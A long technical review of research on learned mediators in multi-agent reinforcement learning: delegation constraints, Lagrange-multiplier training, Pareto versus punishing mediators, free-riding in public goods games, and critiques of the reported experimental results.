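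The mediator satisfies the two constraints in different ways. For the participation constraint, it changes how it acts for agent i to raise i's payoff inside the coalition. For the encouragement constraint, it changes how it acts for the members when i is outside, to lower i's payoff there. Raising the inside payoff can reduce welfare every time the full coalition plays. Lowering the outside payoff doesn't reduce welfare once everyone delegates, but until then it can hurt the members too. In a one-shot game, it also can't reduce the payoff of an agent that best-responds below that agent's punishment value.

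Even when both constraints hold, the agents may not be in equilibrium. The right-hand side is what agent i earns outside the mediator with its current policy, which may be far less than it could earn. If two players in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperated when they played for themselves, a mediator that always cooperated would satisfy both constraints exactly, but each player could withdraw, defect and earn 7 instead of 2. The constraints are a reliable test of equilibrium only once the agents have learned to play well on their own.

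### Whether a suitable mediator always exists

Ivanov and colleagues argue that some mediator can always satisfy the constraints, because it could copy what the agents would do for themselves. Delegating would then make no difference, so both sides of each inequality would be equal. They conclude that a mediated equilibrium always exists.

The first part of the argument is correct, but the example of the two players who always cooperate shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. To get an equilibrium, the mediator has to copy a Nash equilibrium of the original game. An agent that withdraws then faces the same behaviour from the others, so it cannot gain. Every finite one-shot game has a Nash equilibrium, so the conclusion holds for those games. It also holds for finite discounted Markov games in which every agent sees the full state, since these always have an equilibrium in policies that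 depend only on the current state.

If the agents see only part of the state, there may be no equilibrium to copy. In Ivanov and colleagues' model, policies depend only on the current observation, so an agent can forget what it saw or did earlier. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) defines this as imperfect recall. According to *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016), games with imperfect recall can lack a Nash equilibrium in policies that randomise separately at each decision, even with just two players who have opposite interests.

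*Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) gives the example of a penalty kick in which the kicker chooses a side once before the whistle and again just before kicking. The kicker forgets the first choice, and the shot goes wide unless the two agree. If the goalkeeper is more likely to dive left, the kicker should choose right both times, but then the goalkeeper should always dive right. If the goalkeeper is equally likely to dive either way, the kicker should still choose one side with certainty, since any randomness risks a miss, and the goalkeeper should then dive to that side. Therefore, no pair of policies is stable. A kicker who remembered the first choice could toss a coin at the start and stick to the result.

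Even where a copying mediator exists, it adds nothing to welfare. More usefully, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if some joint action in a one-shot game gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium does, a mediator can make that joint action an equilibrium outcome. The mediator plays that joint action if everyone delegates, and otherwise plays the Nash equilibrium actions of those who did. Requiring every player to gain is a serious restriction when delegation lasts only one step.

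### How long delegation lasts

With a longer window, agents can choose whether to delegate only at every k-th step, and no agent can join or leave the coalition in between. The constraints have the same form as before, but they apply only at the steps where agents can choose. An agent can therefore lose at some steps as long as it gains over the whole window.

Ivanov and colleagues call delegation ex-post if it lasts one step, interim if it lasts several and ex-ante if it lasts the whole game. These terms usually refer to what an agent knows when it decides. In *On Incentive Compatibility in Dynamic Mechanism Design With Exit Option* (2019), for example, an interim value is what an agent expects after observing its private information for that period. But under Ivanov and colleagues' ex-post delegation, an agent decides before it knows who else will delegate.

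To show the effect of the window, they use a prisoner's dilemma with two steps. The second step has the payoffs used throughout, so mutual cooperation gives each player 2. The first step has these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, 4 | −5, 7 |
| Defect | 7, −5 | 0, 0 |

At this step, mutual cooperation gives the highest welfare (3), but the first agent loses 1 from it. Each agent again does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and without a mediator both learned to defect at both steps.

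Ivanov and colleagues then added a naive mediator, meaning one that maximises the coalition's reward and ignores the two constraints. It learned to cooperate at both steps when both agents delegated. With k = 1, the first agent should refuse at the first step, because it gets −1 by delegating and 0 by staying out. With k = 2, it must accept or refuse both steps together, and −1 + 2 = 1 is better than 0. Ivanov and colleagues report these probabilities of delegating, averaged over 50 training runs:

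| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1, first step | 0.0128 | 0.9996 |
| k = 1, second step | 0.9966 | 0.9293 |
| k = 2, both steps | 0.9913 | 0.9995 |

The first step with k = 1 also contradicts their paper's claim that the encouragement constraint always holds with only two agents. If the second agent delegates, the first agent gets 0 by staying out and would get −1 by joining, so both constraints fail. However, the mediator cannot fix this by treating outsiders more harshly, because it already defects against the first agent, and 0 is that agent's punishment value.

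The experiment makes the longer window look more valuable than it is, because the mediator was naive. A mediator that respected the participation constraint could get almost as much welfare with k = 1. At the first step, it could always cooperate for the second agent, and cooperate for the first agent with probability 7/8. The first agent would then expect −1 × 7/8 + 7 × 1/8 = 0, the same as outside, and the second agent would expect 2.875. Leaving out discounting, which changes little here, the totals over both steps are:

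| | First agent | Second agent | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Naive mediator, k = 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Mediator that meets the participation constraint, k = 1 | 2 | 4.875 | 6.875 |
| Naive mediator, k = 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

However, the longer window lowers the first agent's payoff from 2 to 1. The agent still delegates because refusing would now also exclude it from cooperation at the second step. If it could choose the window, it would choose k = 1. The constraint guarantees only that an agent does better by delegating than by staying out under the same window, so a designer who lengthens the window can raise welfare and still leave some agents worse off than before.

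In this game, the mediator could use memory instead of the window. Suppose it uses k = 1 but cooperates at the second step only if both agents delegated at the first. The first agent then gets −1 + 2 = 1 by delegating at both steps and 0 by refusing at the first, just as with k = 2. The mediator in the experiment could not do this because its second-step observation did not include the first-step coalition.

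However, memory would not help if the steps came in the opposite order. The first agent would collect its 2 and then refuse the step in which it loses 1, and the mediator would have nothing left to withhold. With k = 2, the agent would have to stay, even though it would gain by leaving. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* deals with a similar problem at the end of a game by adding a final stage, in which the mediator can threaten to move rewards from one agent to another based on how they behaved.

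Commercial contracts involve the same trade-off. Zhang and colleagues describe cable networks that offer new customers a discount for 6 or 12 months and charge a fee for leaving early. A high fee discourages customers from leaving, but it also makes them less willing to sign up. A long commitment window is like a contract that nobody can leave. The agent has to judge the whole period in advance. If the mediator acts badly or the environment changes, the agent can do nothing until the window ends. The window also requires something to hold the agent to its choice. In Ivanov and colleagues' program, a mask does this by removing all the agent's other actions.

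### Announced rules and rules that are still changing

Monderer and Tennenholtz's mediator follows a fixed rule that the players know, so they can work out what will happen if they delegate or withdraw, and the usual equilibrium theory applies. A mediator that is still learning has no fixed rule. The way it acts for a coalition may change with each update, so the agents can find out what delegating or staying out will earn them only by trying it. The mediator has the same difficulty, because how well its actions work depends on the agents' policies, which are also changing.

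In the prisoner's dilemma this can put agents off delegating at first. Let q be the probability that the other agent delegates. Let c be the probability that the mediator cooperates on behalf of each agent when both delegate, choosing for each independently, and d the probability that it cooperates for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating then earns an agent more than defecting by

2qc − (5 + 2q)d

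With the rule from the previous section, c is 1 and d is 0. If agents at first choose equally among cooperating, defecting and delegating, q is 1/3 and delegating is better by about 0.67 from the start. If the mediator also starts at random, c and d are both 1/2, and delegating is worse by 2.5. With q and c unchanged, d would have to fall to about 0.06 before delegating became better. The mediator does learn to defect for lone members, but if the agents have stopped delegating by then, q is close to zero and they have little reason to start again. In the two-step experiment, both agents did learn to delegate at the second step, which has the payoffs of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

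A learning mediator may also fail to carry out a threat. The mediator with memory described above would have to defect at the second step whenever an agent had refused at the first, which lowers welfare by 4 if both agents then delegate. A mediator that keeps adjusting its policy to maximise its members' future reward has an incentive to cooperate instead, and the first agent could then refuse without losing anything. A mediator with a fixed rule would carry out the threat. The principal that Zhang and colleagues study has this advantage because it commits to its policy before the process starts.

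Learners may not delegate even when the mediator's rule is fixed. McAleer and colleagues tested fixed mediators with learning agents in several games and found that some agents did not delegate to the mediator that punishes withdrawals. They proposed the Pareto mediator instead, which changes the agents' actions only if at least two delegate. It picks the outcome with the highest total payoff for the delegating agents, among those that leave each of them at least as well off as if nobody had delegated. With two agents, delegating therefore never lowers an agent's payoff, whatever the other one does, so an agent can try it safely before it knows the rule.

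Announcing the rule helps most if the agents can read it and work out the consequences. Tewolde and colleagues tested this with six language models from 2024 and 2025, which they told to maximise their own points in the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas. Each model proposed a mediator, a vote picked one of the proposals, and the models then decided whether to delegate to it, knowing what it would do in every case. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates, the average rose from 0.07 without a mediator to 0.70 with one. The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 0.86, while GPT-4o, the oldest model, averaged only 0.24. In a simulated population where the more successful models became more common, the average reached 1.00.

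A good rule must be found before it can be announced. In the prisoner's dilemma and a game of trust, 80–89% of the rules the models proposed made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, a public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other's price. Even under a sound rule, GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B often did not delegate.

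## Training the mediator beside the agents

Ivanov and colleagues' 2023 algorithm trains the mediator and the agents at the same time. The mediator estimates the reward each agent will receive, including agents outside the coalition, and keeps adjusting the weight it gives each agent's reward in its objective.

### The networks and what they learn from

The agents still learn independently, each with its own actor and critic. With a commitment window of one step, the mediator changes only one thing for them: each actor gets an extra action, which is to delegate. As before, an agent learns from how each step turned out compared with its critic's prediction:

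δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next observation) − Vᵢ(current observation)

The critic minimises δᵢ², and the actor minimises −δᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ). If the agent delegated, the actor's update changes the probability of delegating, whatever move the mediator then made.

A longer window requires three more changes. The agent also observes the time step, so it can tell when it may delegate. After delegating, it does not learn from the next k − 1 steps, because the mediator chooses its actions during them. It evaluates the decision to delegate by the rewards it received over all k steps, plus its critic's estimate of the rewards after that.

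The mediator's actor uses only one coalition member's observation at a time, but its critic receives the coalition and all the agents' observations. The critic returns a separate value for each agent, inside or outside the coalition. Training requires access to every agent's observations and rewards, but only the actor is needed afterwards.

The separate values let the mediator check its constraints. To estimate what agent i would have earned by staying out, the program gives the critic the same observations with i removed from the coalition. However, the critic learns only from coalitions that form. If nearly all agents delegate, smaller coalitions become rare, and the critic has little recent data for these estimates.

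### Constraints as changing weights

A naive mediator adds up δⱼ over the coalition's members, now using its own critic's values, and makes an action more likely if the sum is positive. Ivanov and colleagues add the participation and encouragement constraints using Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that turn constraints into parts of the objective. Each weight rises while its constraint fails and falls while the constraint is more than satisfied.

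Each agent has two multipliers, λᵢ for the participation constraint and ηᵢ for the encouragement constraint. The combined loss for the action that the mediator takes on behalf of member i is

L = −E[(Σ δⱼ over members j + λᵢδᵢ − Σ ηⱼδⱼ over outsiders j) · log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ, C)]

Each time the networks update, so do the multipliers:

log λᵢ ← log λᵢ − α[Vᵢ(o, C) − Vᵢ(o, C without i)]

log ηⱼ ← log ηⱼ − α[Vⱼ(o, C with j) − Vⱼ(o, C)]

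This procedure is called dual gradient descent. The brackets contain the mediator critic's estimate of what an agent gains by delegating. If this gain is −1 and α is 0.001, its value in the experiments, the multiplier doubles after about 700 updates. The update changes the multiplier's logarithm, so the multiplier stays above zero. With a longer window of k steps, the brackets contain a discounted sum over those steps.

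Minimising this loss amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

Σ rⱼ over members j + λᵢrᵢ − Σ ηⱼrⱼ over outsiders j

When the mediator acts for member i, it gives i's reward more weight than the other members' rewards and gives outsiders' rewards negative weight. These weights keep changing during training.

Ivanov and colleagues stress that the mediator does not punish outsiders and that its members merely cooperate less often when the coalition is incomplete. This is true in their games, where withholding cooperation is the only way to lower an outsider's payoff. In a game where the mediator could harm an outsider without lowering its members' payoffs, the negative weight would reward it for doing so.

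The loss includes two simplifications. First, each agent has one λ and one η for all observations, so a constraint can fail in some situations if it holds comfortably in others. Second, agent i's participation constraint affects only what the mediator does for i, which makes it easier to tell which action caused which payoff.

The second simplification can backfire, because what an agent gains by delegating often depends on how the mediator acts for the others. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma have delegated. If the mediator cooperates for the first player, that player's reward falls by 5 and the second's rises by 7. This adds 2 to the members' total but changes the weighted reward by 2 − 5λ. Once λ exceeds 0.4 for both players, the mediator gets a higher weighted reward by defecting for both, although each player would earn more if the mediator cooperated for both. Delegating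 and staying out then earn the same, so the bracket in the update is zero and λ stops changing.

### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, Ivanov and colleagues tested only the naive mediator. It needs no constraints in this game because the rule that maximises its reward already makes delegating the best choice for the agents. Averaged over 50 training runs, the agents delegated with probabilities 0.96 and 0.967. The mediator cooperated for each agent with probability 0.979 when both had delegated, and with probability about 0.01 for an agent that delegated alone. These averages imply a welfare of about 3.6 out of a possible 4, compared with almost zero without a mediator.

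This result needs explaining, because agents that start out acting randomly lose by delegating to a mediator that also starts out acting randomly. The likely reason is an entropy bonus, a standard addition to the reward that encourages learners to keep their choices varied. In this experiment, the bonus started with a weight of 1 and shrank to almost nothing over 2,000 updates.

With a bonus weight of 1, a learner that has adjusted fully picks each action with probability proportional to e raised to its expected payoff. An agent that expects to lose 2.5 by delegating would therefore still delegate about 7.5% of the time. Cooperating lowers a lone member's payoff by 5, so the mediator would cooperate for a lone member less than 1% of the time. Even with so few agents delegating, delegating is the better choice once the mediator cooperates for lone members less than about 2.5% of the time,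 so it is already better by the time the bonus fades. This depends on the size of the bonus relative to the payoffs, so a designer would have to tune the bonus for each game.

### Free-riding on a public good

With more than two agents, some can profit from the cooperation of others without delegating. In the public goods game, each of N agents either contributes one unit or keeps it. A multiplier b increases the total contribution, and all the agents share the result equally:

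rᵢ = (b/N) × (number of contributions) − (1 if i contributes)

With three agents and b = 2, a contributor gives up 1 unit and every agent, including the contributor, receives 2/3, so each agent earns more by keeping its unit. If everyone contributes, each earns a net 1.

A naive mediator contributes for its members when at least two agents have delegated, since two contributions earn the pair 1/3 each. This is how the payoffs compare with those under a mediator that contributes with probability 0.75 for a pair:

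| Agents that delegate | Naive: member | Naive: outsider | With 0.75: member | With 0.75: outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | – | 1 | – |

Under the naive mediator, two agents delegate and the third free-rides. The third agent earns 4/3 and would earn only 1 by delegating too. If one of the two delegating agents left, the mediator would stop contributing, and that agent would get 0 instead of 1/3. No agent gains by switching on its own, so welfare is 2 rather than the 3 it would be if all three delegated.

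If the mediator contributes for a pair with probability p, the third agent earns 4p/3 by staying out. At p = 0.75, this equals the payoff of 1 it would get by joining. A lower p would also remove the incentive to stay out, but it would reduce the pair's own payoff, so 0.75 is the best choice for a mediator that maximises the welfare of every coalition subject to the constraints. But this leaves the third agent indifferent between joining and staying out. A mediator that contributed only when all three delegated would give it a clear reason to join.

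The mediator trained with both constraints learned to contribute on the agents' behalf with probability 0.774 when two delegate and 0.996 when all three do. If two agents always delegate, the third earns 1.032 by staying out and 0.996 by joining, so full delegation is not quite an equilibrium.

The constraints still hold on average if agents sometimes stay out. When one of the other two is already outside, an agent earns 0.258 by delegating and nothing by staying out. This gain offsets the temptation to free-ride when each agent delegates about 93% of the time. The observed rate was 91.6%, so the mediator appears to have found something close to an equilibrium in which everyone usually delegates. But the figures are averages over ten runs, and a mix of mostly successful runs and a few with a permanent free-rider would produce similar numbers.

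Ivanov and colleagues also tried larger groups. On their scale, 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 that everybody does:

| | 3 agents, b = 2 | 10 agents, b = 2 | 25 agents, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward without a mediator | 0.012 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reward with naive mediator | 0.652 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| Reward with constrained mediator | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Share delegating to naive mediator | 0.658 | 0.159 | 0.121 |
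| Share delegating to constrained mediator | 0.916 | 0.961 | 0.933 |

With three agents, the naive mediator's score is close to the 0.667 expected if one agent free-rides. The naive mediator fails differently in the larger groups, although Ivanov and colleagues describe those results as generally the same. Each contribution returns 0.2 to every agent, so a coalition gains from contributing only if it has more than five members. Six agents could in principle delegate while the rest free-ride, which would give scores of 0.6 and 0.24, but cooperation collapsed completely.

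This probably happens because an agent gains by delegating only if exactly five others do. If six or more others delegate, staying out earns it 0.8 more, so learners leave the coalition until it is too small for the mediator to contribute. With three agents, two of them can settle into delegating much more easily.

The constraints therefore matter far more in the larger groups. To remove a single agent's temptation to stay out, the mediator must contribute for the others with probability at most N(b − 1)/(b(N − 1)), which is about 0.56 for ten agents and 0.83 for 25. With ten agents, about 96% delegated, but the mediator contributed for them only 86% of the time, which accounted for most of the missing welfare.

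The mediator's success with 25 agents is limited evidence that the method scales, because the agents in this game are interchangeable. Ivanov and colleagues could therefore give the mediator only the number of agents that had delegated and make it treat all members of a coalition alike. It had to learn one probability for each of 25 coalition sizes, instead of a policy for each of more than 33 million coalitions. This shortcut would not be available if the agents differed from one another.

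### Ten turns with growing stakes

In the iterated public goods game, agents play ten turns and keep what they earn. Each starts with an endowment of 1 and decides on every turn whether to contribute half of what it currently has. With three agents and a multiplier of 2, everyone's endowment grows by half on each turn if all contribute, and reaches 57.7 at the end. With ten agents and a multiplier of 5, it triples on each turn and reaches 59,049. The scores are:

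| | 3 agents, k = 1 | 3 agents, k = 10 | 10 agents, k = 1 | 10 agents, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naive mediator | 0.145 | 0.963 | 0.0 | 0.788 |
| Constrained mediator | 0.478 | 0.986 | 0.729 | 0.787 |

The scores appear to be the average final endowment divided by its value under full cooperation, since agents that never contribute end with 1, and 1/57.7 is 0.017.

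With three agents and k = 1, two-thirds of the agents delegated to the naive mediator. If the same agent stays out on every turn, the two that delegate end with 4.7 each and the free-rider ends with 15.7. The average is 8.3, or 0.145 of the maximum, which matches the reported score. Ivanov and colleagues treat this as the same free-riding as in the one-shot game.

But the free-rider is making a mistake here. If it delegates for one turn instead of staying out, it loses a sixth of its endowment and makes each of the others richer by a third of that endowment. They contribute half of this gain on the next turn, and the free-rider's share of the doubled contributions is two-ninths of its endowment, more than the sixth it gave up. Staying out is better only on the last turn. If the naive mediator contributes for everyone who delegates, as its objective requires, the free-rider could delegate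 for nine turns, stay out on the tenth and end with 64.1 instead of 15.7.

The agent probably misses this because it observes only its own endowment and the turn number. After the agent delegates, its critic receives a smaller endowment as input than it otherwise would, and no information that the other agents have become richer.

This also suggests another explanation for the results with k = 10. Ivanov and colleagues conclude from their experiments that a longer window gives the mediator more power, but it also changes how the agents learn. An agent that delegates for all ten turns learns from the total reward it actually received, so it can compare 57.7 with 15.7 directly, and even the naive mediator then works.

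They suggest that the constrained mediator reached only 0.478 with k = 1 because of either the single multiplier per agent or the limited power of short windows. The short window cannot be the obstacle, because a score of 1 is possible with k = 1. Suppose the mediator contributes on each turn only if all three agents delegate. An agent that stays out then keeps its endowment unchanged, while delegating would increase it by half, so full delegation is an equilibrium.

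The averages suggest that four of the ten runs reached full cooperation and six ended with a permanent free-rider. That split would give a score of about 0.49, with 80% of the agents delegating, and the reported figures are 0.478 and 80%. The mediator also contributed for its members 99.7% of the time, so it evidently did not withhold contributions to deter the free-rider in the failed runs.

A likely reason is that the encouragement constraint was already satisfied. Joining would raise the free-rider's return on nine of the ten turns, and the mediator's critic can estimate this because it sees all the endowments. Because all the turns share one multiplier, η would shrink, and the mediator would behave like a naive one. The constraint requires delegating to be worthwhile but doesn't ensure that the agent learns that it is.

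With ten agents and k = 10, the constraints made no difference to the score, although the share of agents that delegated was higher with them (0.907 versus 0.852). Ivanov and colleagues are referring to this run when they write that even the constrained mediator did not secure full delegation. If one of the ten agents stayed out for a whole game, the score would fall to about 0.43. Averages near 0.79 therefore suggest that many games had full delegation and a few went badly.

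### When the best outcome needs a sacrifice

In the games so far, a mediator could in principle achieve the highest possible welfare, as it always can in symmetric games. To test a case where it cannot, Ivanov and colleagues gave the second player in a prisoner's dilemma an extra action:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 5, 0 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

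Without a mediator, both players defect, for a welfare of 2. The highest possible welfare is 5, but the second player gets 0 in that outcome. A naive mediator aims for it anyway, so the second player would do better by defecting on its own, which gets it at least 1. In the experiment, the second player delegated with probability 0.002, and welfare stayed at about 2. The first player delegated with probability of about 0.61, since the mediator defected for it and the choice made no difference.

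A mediator that respects the participation constraint has to give the second player an expected payoff of at least 1. The best way to do so is to choose mutual cooperation or sacrifice with equal probability. The second player then expects exactly 1 and the first 3.5, for a welfare of 4.5, which is 0.5 less than if the players could not refuse.

The constrained mediator learned to choose mutual cooperation with probability 0.601 and sacrifice with probability 0.398. The players delegated with probabilities 0.995 and 0.982, and welfare was about 4.35. Welfare is about 0.1 lower than with an equal mix, but the second player gets 0.2 more when both delegate, which gives it a positive reason to join. This small loss seems worthwhile, because an exactly indifferent agent has little reason to delegate.

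This game also shows why the weights have to keep changing. If the first player's multiplier is negligible, mutual cooperation is worth 4 + 2λ to the mediator and sacrifice is worth 5, where λ is the second player's multiplier. The mediator should always choose sacrifice when λ is below 0.5 and always choose mutual cooperation when it is above 0.5. At 0.5 the two are worth the same, so no fixed weight makes the mediator prefer an equal mix to always choosing one of them.

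During training, the second player's payoff falls when the mediator chooses sacrifice too often. This raises λ, which pushes the mediator back towards cooperation. The mediator's mix of the two can oscillate around the right one without settling, although the entropy bonus dampens the swings. Ivanov and colleagues also kept λ between about 0.02 and 55 so that the constraint would neither vanish nor dominate. Their averages over 50 runs are close to the optimum, but don't show whether each run settled.

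### Whether the learned behaviour is an equilibrium

Ivanov and colleagues' results contradict their claim that any behaviour that emerges is an equilibrium by design. The permanent free-rider in the iterated game could have quadrupled its payoff, so its behaviour was not a best response. The agents had stopped improving only because their learning method did not find the improvement.

An updated version of the paper repeats the claim but describes the agents as only "myopically rational", meaning that they make beneficial actions more likely as they learn. This is more accurate, but much weaker than equilibrium. Ivanov and colleagues report no direct test for equilibrium, though one would be easy to run. They could freeze the mediator and all agents but one, retrain that agent from scratch, and measure how much more it earns.

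Ivanov and colleagues also give no proof that training converges. The agents, the mediator and the multipliers are all updated at once, so each must adjust to changes in the others. The best evidence that this can work comes from the one-shot public goods game and the sacrifice game, where learned policies came close to the calculated optimum. But these are very small problems, which they chose because the solutions are known.

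For the same reason, they did not compare their method with others, arguing that any method that simply maximises welfare would easily find the optimum. That is reasonable given that they wanted to know whether agents would delegate, but a comparison with a fixed mediator would still have been useful. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods games, a mediator that cooperates only when everyone delegates makes full cooperation an equilibrium and needs no training. Running the same agents with that rule would have separated the difficulty of learning to delegate from that of learning to mediate.

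The only outside test discussed here is less favourable. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, ran the published code on a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. The naive mediator came second among the methods they compared. The constrained mediator did worse and converged to neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection. This is surprising because the naive mediator's best rule already satisfies both constraints in this game, so the multipliers should have shrunk until they had no effect.

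Zhu and colleagues suggest two causes: inaccurate value estimates, since each agent treats the others as a fixed part of its environment, and the changing multipliers, which alter the mediator's objective at every step. The simplified participation constraint may also have contributed. In their game, the mediator's objective stops favouring cooperation for an agent once that agent's λ exceeds 1, even if both agents have delegated. λ could easily rise that far early in training, when agents still do worse by delegating. Poor tuning is another possible explanation, because Zhu and colleagues were testing a rival method and their tables of settings list neither a learning rate for the multipliers nor a commitment window.

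### Attempts to go further

Zhu and colleagues also tried a longer game, in which two agents move along a row of four positions for 16 steps. Each gains by advancing towards the other's starting point but makes the other lose twice as much, so if both advance all the way, each loses 3 per step. If both stay at their starting points, neither loses anything. Neither the mediated agents nor those trained with the other existing methods learned to stay there.

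Zhu and colleagues' own method succeeded without a mediator. On each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. The proposals bind only if everyone commits. Otherwise, the agents act independently. Unlike the agents of Ivanov and colleagues, these agents also learn how their proposals affect the others' willingness to commit. In a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, groups of up to ten agents agreed to more than 99% of joint proposals. Welfare was almost the maximum with two or three agents, but only about 3.7 out of 5 with ten. Training took 4 hours with two agents and 32 hours with ten.

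A brief search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that trains a mediator agents can delegate to in a larger environment, but the search was too limited to rule one out. Tewolde and colleagues studied language models that delegated to fixed rules in four one-shot games, so no mediator was learning.

The closest later work is *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Its mediator learns, but it only chooses who moves first at each stage and never acts for the agents. It maximises the return of the worst-off agent instead of the total. For example, if two players want to go out together but one prefers a film and the other a ballet, whoever moves first gets its preference, so a fair mediator lets them take turns moving first.

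That work's method of updating the agents and the mediator one at a time, while the others stay fixed, could carry over to delegating mediators. The paper proves that under certain conditions this leads to optimally fair policies, if all the learners know how the environment works. The proof assumes that followers respond to the leader in a predictable, short-sighted way, which agents deciding whether to delegate may not necessarily do. In the paper's experiments, learners that updated simultaneously usually reached similar solutions, so taking turns may matter more for the proof than in practice.

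## What to do when only some agents delegate, and whose welfare counts

Learning agents rarely all start delegating at once, so a mediator spends much of training with only some of them in its coalition. How it acts during that time largely determines whether the agents learn to delegate at all. In 2021, McAleer and colleagues compared a rule that uses the coalition to punish the agents outside it with one that uses it only to benefit its members.

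### Two rules for an incomplete coalition

In this model, each agent submits an ordinary action and states whether it delegates. Call the submitted joint action s and the set of delegating agents D. The mediator can replace the actions of agents in D, which produces a new joint action s′, but it can't change the other agents' actions. Unlike a Markov mediator, it sees those other agents' actions. It also needs to know, or at least estimate, each agent's payoff from every joint action.

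While anyone stays out, the punishing mediator chooses s′ to

minimise Σ uᵢ(s′), summed over all outsiders i

Once everyone delegates, it chooses s′ to

maximise Σ uᵢ(s′), summed over all agents i

The first problem doesn't include the members' payoffs, so the mediator will accept any loss to its members to lower an outsider's payoff slightly. McAleer and colleagues give the example of a restaurant-booking platform. If one customer books without the platform's help, the platform sends all the others to the same restaurant, and many of them get no table either.

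The Pareto mediator takes its name from the Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Once at least two agents delegate, it chooses s′ to

maximise Σ uᵢ(s′), summed over all members i of D,

subject to uᵢ(s′) ≥ uᵢ(s) for every member i

Since s is the submitted joint action, each member helps to set a floor under its own payoff by what it submits.

### What the Pareto rule does with two players

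McAleer and colleagues work through a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| Submitted actions | At most one player delegates | Both players delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The mediator changes only the last row. When one player submits "cooperate" and the other "defect", the defector must get at least 3, and no other outcome gives it that much. When both submit "defect", each must get at least 1, and the best outcome that meets this requirement is mutual cooperation. So both players delegate and submit "defect", and the mediator cooperates for both.

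This is an equilibrium, because a player who withdraws gets at most 1 and a player who submits "cooperate" gets 0. Delegating and submitting "defect" is also at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other player does.

Players have to submit "defect" in order to cooperate because the submitted actions work like opening positions in a bargain, and a player who opens with a concession may have to keep it. The same thing happens in Chicken. If both drivers submit "go" and delegate, the mediator makes both yield, which is an equilibrium with the highest possible welfare. The Pareto mediator makes it safe to delegate a given action, but the action itself can still be risky. A driver who submits "go" gets 0 if the other driver goes without delegating, and would have got 2 by yielding.

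McAleer and colleagues prove two results for two-player games:

1. Delegating an action never earns a player less than playing the same action without delegating. If the other player stays out, the mediator changes nothing, and if the other player delegates, the constraint protects both.
2. Any equilibrium without randomisation in which both players delegate has at least as much welfare as any such equilibrium of the original game.

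The second result does not cover equilibria in which a player does not delegate, although the paper's introduction states it for all equilibria without randomisation. Suppose two players get 10 each if both choose one option, 5 each if both choose another, and nothing if they choose differently. Both choosing the worse option without delegating is still an equilibrium, because neither can improve on it alone. The results therefore show that players lose nothing by trying the mediator, but not that they will end up using it.

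### A third player can free-ride

With three or more players, delegating can be the worse choice. In the three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2, suppose all players submit "keep", so each is due 0. If two of them delegate, the Pareto mediator contributes for both, because each then gets 1/3. The third player gets 4/3 by staying out but only 1 by joining.

The members are better off than if nobody had delegated, as the mediator guarantees. But the first result above no longer holds, since the third player would lose 1/3 by delegating. Here the Pareto mediator behaves exactly like Ivanov and colleagues' naive mediator, which failed to prevent free-riding. McAleer and colleagues did not test their learners on such a game, and there is little reason to expect a better result.

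With a lower multiplier, the outcome can depend on how the Pareto mediator breaks ties, which its rule leaves open. Tewolde and colleagues use a multiplier of 1.5 and count a kept unit as a payoff of 1, so each player gets 1 if all keep and 1.5 if all contribute. If only two contribute, they get 1 each and the third player gets 2. When two players have delegated and everyone has submitted "keep", the mediator can contribute both members' units or keep them, because the members get 1 either way. If it contributes, the third player gets 2 by staying out and 1.5 by delegating, and staying out is never worse than delegating. If it keeps the units, the third player gets only 1 by staying out and has a good reason to join.

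The punishing mediator avoids this problem because it stops contributing as soon as anyone stays out. With a multiplier of 2, each member of a pair gives up only 1/3 as a result. A mediator that falls back on the original game's equilibrium whenever anyone stays out would also stop contributing here, without being designed to harm anyone. This rule seems the best of the three for a public good, as long as the agents can learn that they all need to delegate.

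### How learning agents responded

McAleer and colleagues argue for the Pareto mediator mainly because of what happens before the agents reach an equilibrium. They tested both mediators in four kinds of games. In the first three, the learners usually picked the action that had worked best so far and tried random actions less and less often.

The first test used games with random payoffs between 0 and 1, small enough for the mediators to search every outcome. With two players and two actions each, the punishing mediator could match the Pareto mediator. The punishing mediator did worse as the number of players or actions grew, and very few agents delegated to it in games with many actions.

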